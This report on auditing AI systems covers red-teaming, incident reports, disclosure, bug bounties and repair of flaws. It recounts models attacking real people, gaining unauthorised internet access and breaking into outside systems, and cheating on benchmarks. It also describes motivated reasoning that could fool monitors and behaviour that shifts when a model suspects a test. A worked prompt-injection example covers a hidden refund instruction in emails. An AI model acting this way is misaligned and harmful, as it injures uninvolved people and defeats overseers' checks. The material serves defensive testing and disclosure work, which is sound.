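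The share of runs with an attack that included any written reasoning about real-world harm ranged from 11% to 57% across models. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For instance, it inferred from a settings file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, though a person using such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* notes the Institute's caveat that written reasoning alone can't establish what caused the behaviour.

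Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in the Institute's test. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

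In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Newer Claude models also did better in the Institute's replays, and Opus 5.5 never attacked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the improvement is due to better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

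Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness of being tested may explain part of the improvement, because Opus 5.5 wrote more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. If so, some of the improvement could disappear in real use. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In separate simulations, the Institute found that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. More realistic tests are probably the best way to settle the dispute over the Claude models. If Opus 5.5 still refrains when it shows no sign of recognising the test, better training is the more likely explanation.

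Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has correctly identified the simulation. There is a reasonable case for discounting such behaviour, since attacking an invented person harms nobody. But in July, Mythos 5 gave the same justification when its target was real, and some models describe ordinary use as a simulation. The recommendation is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but the rate of bad behaviour in recognised simulations is a poor estimate of the rate among customers.

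### Keeping test agents away from real systems

OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents. During tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. One of these organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. That incident was also a case of cheating, because the models were trying to get the solution to a benchmark, according to The Decoder.

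Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems. All four happened in misconfigured tests from the same outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it discovered that this search had missed some tests with internet access, and it found the fourth incident, from January, among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

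An owner can't count on finding such an incident afterwards, so it has to keep the agent from reaching anything real. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Before each run, the tester should try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine and confirm that the attempt fails. The environment should contain no working passwords or payment details, and somebody should watch outgoing traffic and be able to stop the run. The Institute noticed its own incident because of unusual data transfers, and iTnews reports that the Institute is adding live monitoring and finer network controls. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

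Isolating an agent from the internet gives it one more sign that it is in a test. Simulated websites and replies help, as in the Institute's replays, but they have to be convincing. When isolation and realism conflict, isolation should come first, because a badly isolated test can harm people who never agreed to take part, which is worse than wasting the tester's money on a test the agent recognises.

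### Leaked test cases

Developers train models on huge collections of text, which may include public benchmarks and their answers. A model can then score well by repeating what it has seen. In a behaviour audit, the usual sign of such a leak is that the model refuses every well-known jailbreak but complies with new ones of the same kind. Training on published attacks makes a product safer against them, but its score on those attacks then exaggerates how well it would resist others.

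The tutor's company could measure this by writing 400 cases, splitting them at random and publishing half. At first the tutor should fail about equally often on both halves. If a later version fails 3% of the public cases and 12% of the private ones, the gap is too large to be chance, and the most likely explanation is that somebody trained the model on the published half.

NIST began a blind testing programme in July 2026. Researchers contribute datasets and tasks, developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests the models on data that the developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST plans to expand it in four phases and warns that the early results may not predict performance in other uses.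 The programme doesn't yet measure refusals or other safety behaviour, but auditors could use the same method.

Even secret questions can leak, because the provider receives a copy whenever a tester sends them to a model on its servers. The tester should get the provider to promise not to keep the questions or train on them, and should also retire some of the questions after each audit.

### The wrong version

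A correct result can describe something that customers don't use.

| What the tester examined | How it may differ from the product | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer interface | No app instructions, saved memories or age settings; different filters | Repeat a random sample in the app |
| Consumer app | Settings vary by account, country and date | Record all three, and test several kinds of account |
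| Pre-release checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | Later training can change its behaviour | Repeat the important cases on the released model |
| Model with safeguards off | The product may block what the model would do | Test with safeguards on as well |

The Mythos 5 incident is easy to misread for this reason. iTnews reports that Anthropic offers the model only by invitation and without the safety classifiers (filters that look for harmful use) built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. The Institute also said its test conditions didn't match commercial use. The incident is good evidence of how the underlying model can behave, but it can't show how often Fable 5 would do the same with its filters on.

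Behaviour can also change before release. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on Mythos Preview, describes severe misbehaviour in earlier versions that Anthropic didn't see in the final one. An auditor who tested only an earlier version would probably have judged the final one too harshly, even though the findings were accurate for the version tested.

Different versions of a model may share a name. In the Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model completed a simulated attack on a network in 3 of 10 attempts. About a month after the model's launch, a newer checkpoint with the same name completed it in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the newer checkpoint also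 completed a second simulation, which no model had done before. In the first evaluation, performance was still improving at the highest limit tested, 100 million tokens, so results also depend on how much text the model may process.

Results on dangerous abilities go out of date especially fast. The Institute has found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months. If the doubling time is four months, a result from eight months ago understates that length by a factor of four. Every published result should give the test dates, the exact version, the interface, the safeguards and the budget. A buyer can then check which of these still match the product, and should repeat at least a small sample of the tests if any don't.

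### Failures that outside tests tend to miss

Some failures are too rare for a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs to find reliably. If a product fails dangerously in one conversation in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that an audit of 10,000 conversations will miss the failure. With a million conversations a day, the product would fail about ten times daily. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on situations where failure seems likely, but they then can't estimate the overall rate. The owner's logs, user complaints and incident reports are better places to look for failures that nobody expected.

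Other problems take months to develop. A pupil might stop attempting homework without an AI tutor, or a lonely user might come to depend on a chatbot, even though each reply looks harmless on its own. An auditor can keep some test accounts active for months to see how saved memories change the answers. But an invented user can't become dependent, so measuring the effect on people requires a long study of real users, with their consent.

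Failures inside the developer are even harder for outsiders to find, because outsiders may not even know that a system exists. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. When OpenAI models broke into other organisations' systems, one internal research model was also mainly responsible, so even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would not have found the problem. Finding it would have required access to OpenAI's internal systems and logs.

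## Reporting, disclosing, repairing and retesting

The engineers who repair a weakness usually weren't present when the testers found it, so they need a report that lets them reproduce the failure, find its cause and later check that the failure no longer occurs.

### What a usable report contains

For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 schemes for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that a report should give the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, because laws differ between places. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name, but someone who reports a fault "in Claude" could mean any of several models, with extended reasoning on or off, on the website or inside another company's coding tool.

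The furniture shop's testers might write up the hidden refund instruction in either of these ways:

| Part of the report | Weak write-up | Strong write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "AI assistant vulnerable to prompt injection" | "Anyone who emails the shop can refund any order to any card" |
| Version and date | "The chatbot, November" | Copy of the live assistant, 12 November 2026, with the exact model version, hidden instructions and tool settings |
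| Attempts | "We were able to trigger a refund" | 6 refunds from 40 emails (8 wordings, 5 tries each); none from the same emails without the instruction |
| Evidence | Screenshot of the assistant confirming a refund | The emails, the requests to the refund service and the payment records; one £1 refund on the live product |
| Severity | "Critical, because AI is high-risk" | Critical: an outsider can take up to £200 per refund without buying anything, and no alert went off |
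| Limits | None given | English only; single emails; no attachments |
| Repair | "Strengthen the prompt" | In the refund service, replace the administrator account with one limited to the sender's orders and original card |

The weak version is accurate, but an engineer who read it would probably add a sentence to the hidden instructions and close the case. The strong version identifies the layer to change and includes a success rate that the shop can compare with the retest result.

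A report on a behaviour audit should also give the standard and the pass mark, a separate rate and margin of error for each behaviour, and the judge model's error rates. It should list every measurement the auditors made, including those that showed nothing, so that readers can allow for false alarms. It should disclose who paid for the audit and whether the company reviewed the text before publication.

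### Whom to tell, and when

A hired tester reports to the client, but an outsider first has to work out who can repair the flaw. This often means sending the same input to the model without the application's instructions and tools. The outsider should report the flaw to the model's developer if the failure recurs, or to the application's owner if it depends on the application's tools or data.

The refund attack concerns both the shop and the model's developer. Testers should tell the shop first because its money is at risk and it can change the refund account immediately. The developer may also want the emails, but testers under contract need the shop's permission to share them, so the contract should cover this.

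In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among the policies that mentioned each issue, all nine accepted reports of unauthorised access to data and 10 of 14 accepted prompt injection, but only 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Some policies have changed since the study ended in August 2025. When a company has no channel, a tester can try a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which takes reports about any company's system and lets the reporter stay anonymous.

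In ordinary software, researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. A single deadline suits AI systems less well, because a shop can narrow a permission in a day, while a developer may need months to retrain a model and may never stop every variation of a jailbreak. It is better to agree a date based on the repair, and to publish earlier if criminals are already using the attack. Researchers should also report whether the flaw is already public. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients consider this critical for setting priorities, yet reporters are asked for it in only two of the 12 schemes.

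Testers can usually publish the type of attack, the versions affected, the success rate and the repair. They should withhold prompts that still work and any dangerous answers, as the GAO did with its prompts. Once the shop has fixed its refund account, publishing the exact email does little harm and helps other shops test their own accounts.

Sexual images of children, including those generated by a model, need separate handling because keeping or sending them as evidence may be a crime. A tester who finds such images should stop and use the official legal route instead of attaching them to a report.

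### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

Ordinary vulnerability reporting suits a fault in one product, because the owner can patch it and then let the researcher publish. A jailbreak that works on four companies' models has no single owner and no common patch. If the researcher publishes after one company has blocked it, the other three are still exposed. Waiting for the slowest company could delay publication indefinitely. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another.

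The researcher also has to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so they built FLARE-AI, a free form that can send one report to many recipients. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can then download the report or send it to their choice of developers, security agencies and incident databases. This should save a lot of duplicated work, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

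Developers have also started sharing information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published an update on threats and vulnerabilities in February 2026. Developers outside the Forum may still get no warning.

Companies and governments also need a common way to rate a jailbreak's severity. In June 2026 the US government shut down two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the three words in its title were behind the decision, and that the security specialist Katie Moussouris examined the jailbreak and found it easy. But an easy jailbreak isn't necessarily dangerous, and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (AI Frontiers) calls this one an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

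After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a 0-to-4 severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Like the Frontier Model Forum's later draft, the scale gives its lowest rating to jailbreaks that offer attackers nothing new. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

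The scale also gives the maximum discoverability score to a jailbreak that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives easy but unhelpful jailbreaks a low rating, because one such jailbreak had just taken its models offline. Tom's Hardware notes that under the Forum's draft, even a jailbreak that scores zero should go through a company's normal procedures.

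### What bug bounties pay for

Bounty programmes pay much more readily for security flaws than for bad answers. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its security rewards to as much as $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional finding, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The company pays extra for good reports because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the fault.

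Some of the most serious flaws that bounty hunters find are in ordinary software. Researchers at the startup Hacktron AI used a weakness in OpenAI's community forum software to get into an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that the researchers proved their access by submitting a proposed change to the code, without exploring sensitive information. OpenAI then fixed the flaws.

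In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for safety problems. It covers attacks in which text from an outsider hijacks a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it would exclude some serious attacks, such as the furniture shop's hidden instruction, which works only 15% of the time.

OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company runs a private programme for universal jailbreaks in biology (OpenAI, 2026). It doubled the reward to $50,000 in July, but applicants need approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also focuses on universal jailbreaks, and the company takes reports of cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne. A company may therefore accept a researcher's report of a narrow jailbreak without paying for it.

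Bounty programmes are also receiving far more reports because researchers now use AI to write them. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackerOne's report volume rose 22% in the third quarter of 2026. The company now checks researchers' identities and uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. A report with no version number or success rate is likely to do badly in this screening.

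### Why so many findings stay open

The most detailed public figures on repairs come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. Its *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* gives the main results for 2026, and its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* gives those for the year before.

| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of findings in AI tests | 32% | 32% (12% across all tests) |
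| High-risk AI findings that customers fixed | 21% | 38% |
| Time to fix those findings | 19 days | 36 days |

Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) describes AI applications as producing high-risk findings at 2.7 times the rate of conventional software. These figures alone don't establish that, because the 32% is a share of findings, not a number of weaknesses per product. If a test of an ordinary website finds 25 problems and three are high-risk, the share is 12%. If a test of an AI assistant finds nine problems and three are high-risk, the share is 33%, although both products have the same number of serious flaws. AI applications may still be riskier, since they add new weaknesses to those of conventional software.

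The customers may also differ. Companies probably pay for an AI test when a product is new or handles sensitive data, whereas many ordinary websites have been tested every year and had their worst flaws fixed long ago. Cobalt's testers presumably rated the severity of what they found, and their employer benefits if AI looks dangerous. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed the data independently, which makes errors in the analysis less likely but doesn't change who bought the tests or how testers rated the findings.

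The low repair rate also has several possible causes. Gunter Ollman, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes it largely to faults inside models, which customers often can't fix themselves. This is plausible for prompt injection, but a customer can still limit what a hijacked model can do. Some customers may also have decided that a flaw rated high-risk would do them little harm. According to Cobalt's 2025 report, many organisations accept such risks to launch quickly.

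Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) interprets the rise in repair time from 19 to 36 days as good news, because customers who once fixed only the easy problems have moved on to harder ones. This could explain the rise. If 21 of every 100 findings still take an average of 19 days to fix, another 17 that take 57 days would raise the average to 36. But the average would also be 36 days if every repair had become slower. Cobalt calls the 19 days a mean in one report and a median in the other, so the two figures may not be comparable.

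The mix of findings has also changed. Prompt injection made up 11.5% of findings in Cobalt's AI tests in 2024 and 37.6% in its 2026 data. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference between the years comes from customers' efforts.

The half-life, the time it takes to fix half of the high-risk findings, is a better measure of speed because it also counts findings that are still open. In Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which covers all kinds of product, the half-life is 10 days for the fastest organisations and 249 days for the slowest tenth. In the same report, 57% of senior executives thought their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the staff doing the work agreed, so an owner who wants to know whether repairs are on time should ask those staff.

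### Repairs that remove a weakness, and repairs that block a wording

The shop could respond to the refund attack in several ways:

| Repair | What the shop or its supplier does | Effect on the attack | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Refunds go only to the sender's own orders and original card | Removes the theft, whatever the email contains | The assistant may still send a strange reply |
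| Human approval | Staff confirm every refund above £50 | Stops large thefts if staff check the order | Staff approve without looking; small refunds still go through |
| Filter | Software rejects emails with hidden text | Blocks attacks like the known ones | New methods get past it; some genuine emails don't |
| Changed instructions | The shop tells the assistant to ignore commands in emails | Often blocks only the reported wording | An attacker rephrases the command |
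| Retraining | The supplier trains the model to resist such commands | Lowers the success rate for many wordings | Some attacks still work; other behaviour may change |

Only the narrower permissions remove this weakness, because the refund service enforces them even when an attacker fully controls the assistant. The other repairs are still useful. A filter that the shop can install in an hour is a good temporary measure while engineers rebuild the refund account, as long as nobody marks the finding as fixed once the filter is in place.

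Cobalt's case studies include both kinds of repair. At a financial company, testers got a fraud detection system to reveal customers' personal data, and part of the fix was to give the model access only to the fields it needed. At an educational software company, testers got an AI tutor to discuss topics unsuitable for its pupils. Cobalt recommended stricter input checks, better output filters and revised instructions, but a newly worded prompt might get past all of them.

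Behaviour failures are often harder to repair because the owner can't simply withdraw a permission the product needs. A homework tutor, for example, has to write text. Its owner can combine several imperfect safeguards or change the product. If the tutor could only attach short comments to a pupil's own draft, it would have much more trouble producing a whole essay.

### Retesting the repair

The retest should begin with the original attack under the original conditions. The number of attempts needed depends on the repair. If the shop has narrowed what the refund account can do, the testers can send forged requests straight to the refund service, and a few of each kind will show whether it enforces the new rules. If the shop has only changed the assistant's instructions, 40 unsuccessful attack emails are weak evidence that the repair works, because by the 3/*n* rule the attack could still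 succeed about 7% of the time.

Testers then need to vary the attack, for example by changing its wording or language, moving the instruction to an attachment or a customer's name, or spreading it over several emails. As with the tutor's weekly requests, hiding some successful attacks from the engineers also helps. If the known attacks stop working but most of the hidden ones still succeed, the engineers have blocked particular wordings without fixing the weakness. Testers should also adapt their attacks to the new defence, because real attackers will.

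The useful attacks then become regression tests, which the shop reruns after every change to the model, instructions or tools. Each test should save the full set-up and check the payment log. The shop also has to run each test enough times to catch attacks that only work occasionally. If an attack that works 15% of the time comes back after an update, one run has a 15% chance of catching it, ten runs about 80%, and 20 runs about 96%.

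A repair can also make the product worse for honest users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cyber filters to block more doubtful requests than those of earlier models, and accepts that this stops more harmless work. To measure this effect, Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each attack prompt with a similar harmless one and reports needless refusals separately from harmful answers. The shop could do the same by pairing each attack with a genuine email about a refund. If a new filter stops nearly every attack but also rejects 3% of genuine emails, a shop that receives 500 genuine emails a day will turn away about 15 customers. It would probably do better to limit what the refund account can do and relax the filter.

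Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should close the finding. If the weakness is in the supplier's model and the shop can't remove it, the shop should record the remaining risk, name the manager who accepted it and set a date for the next retest.
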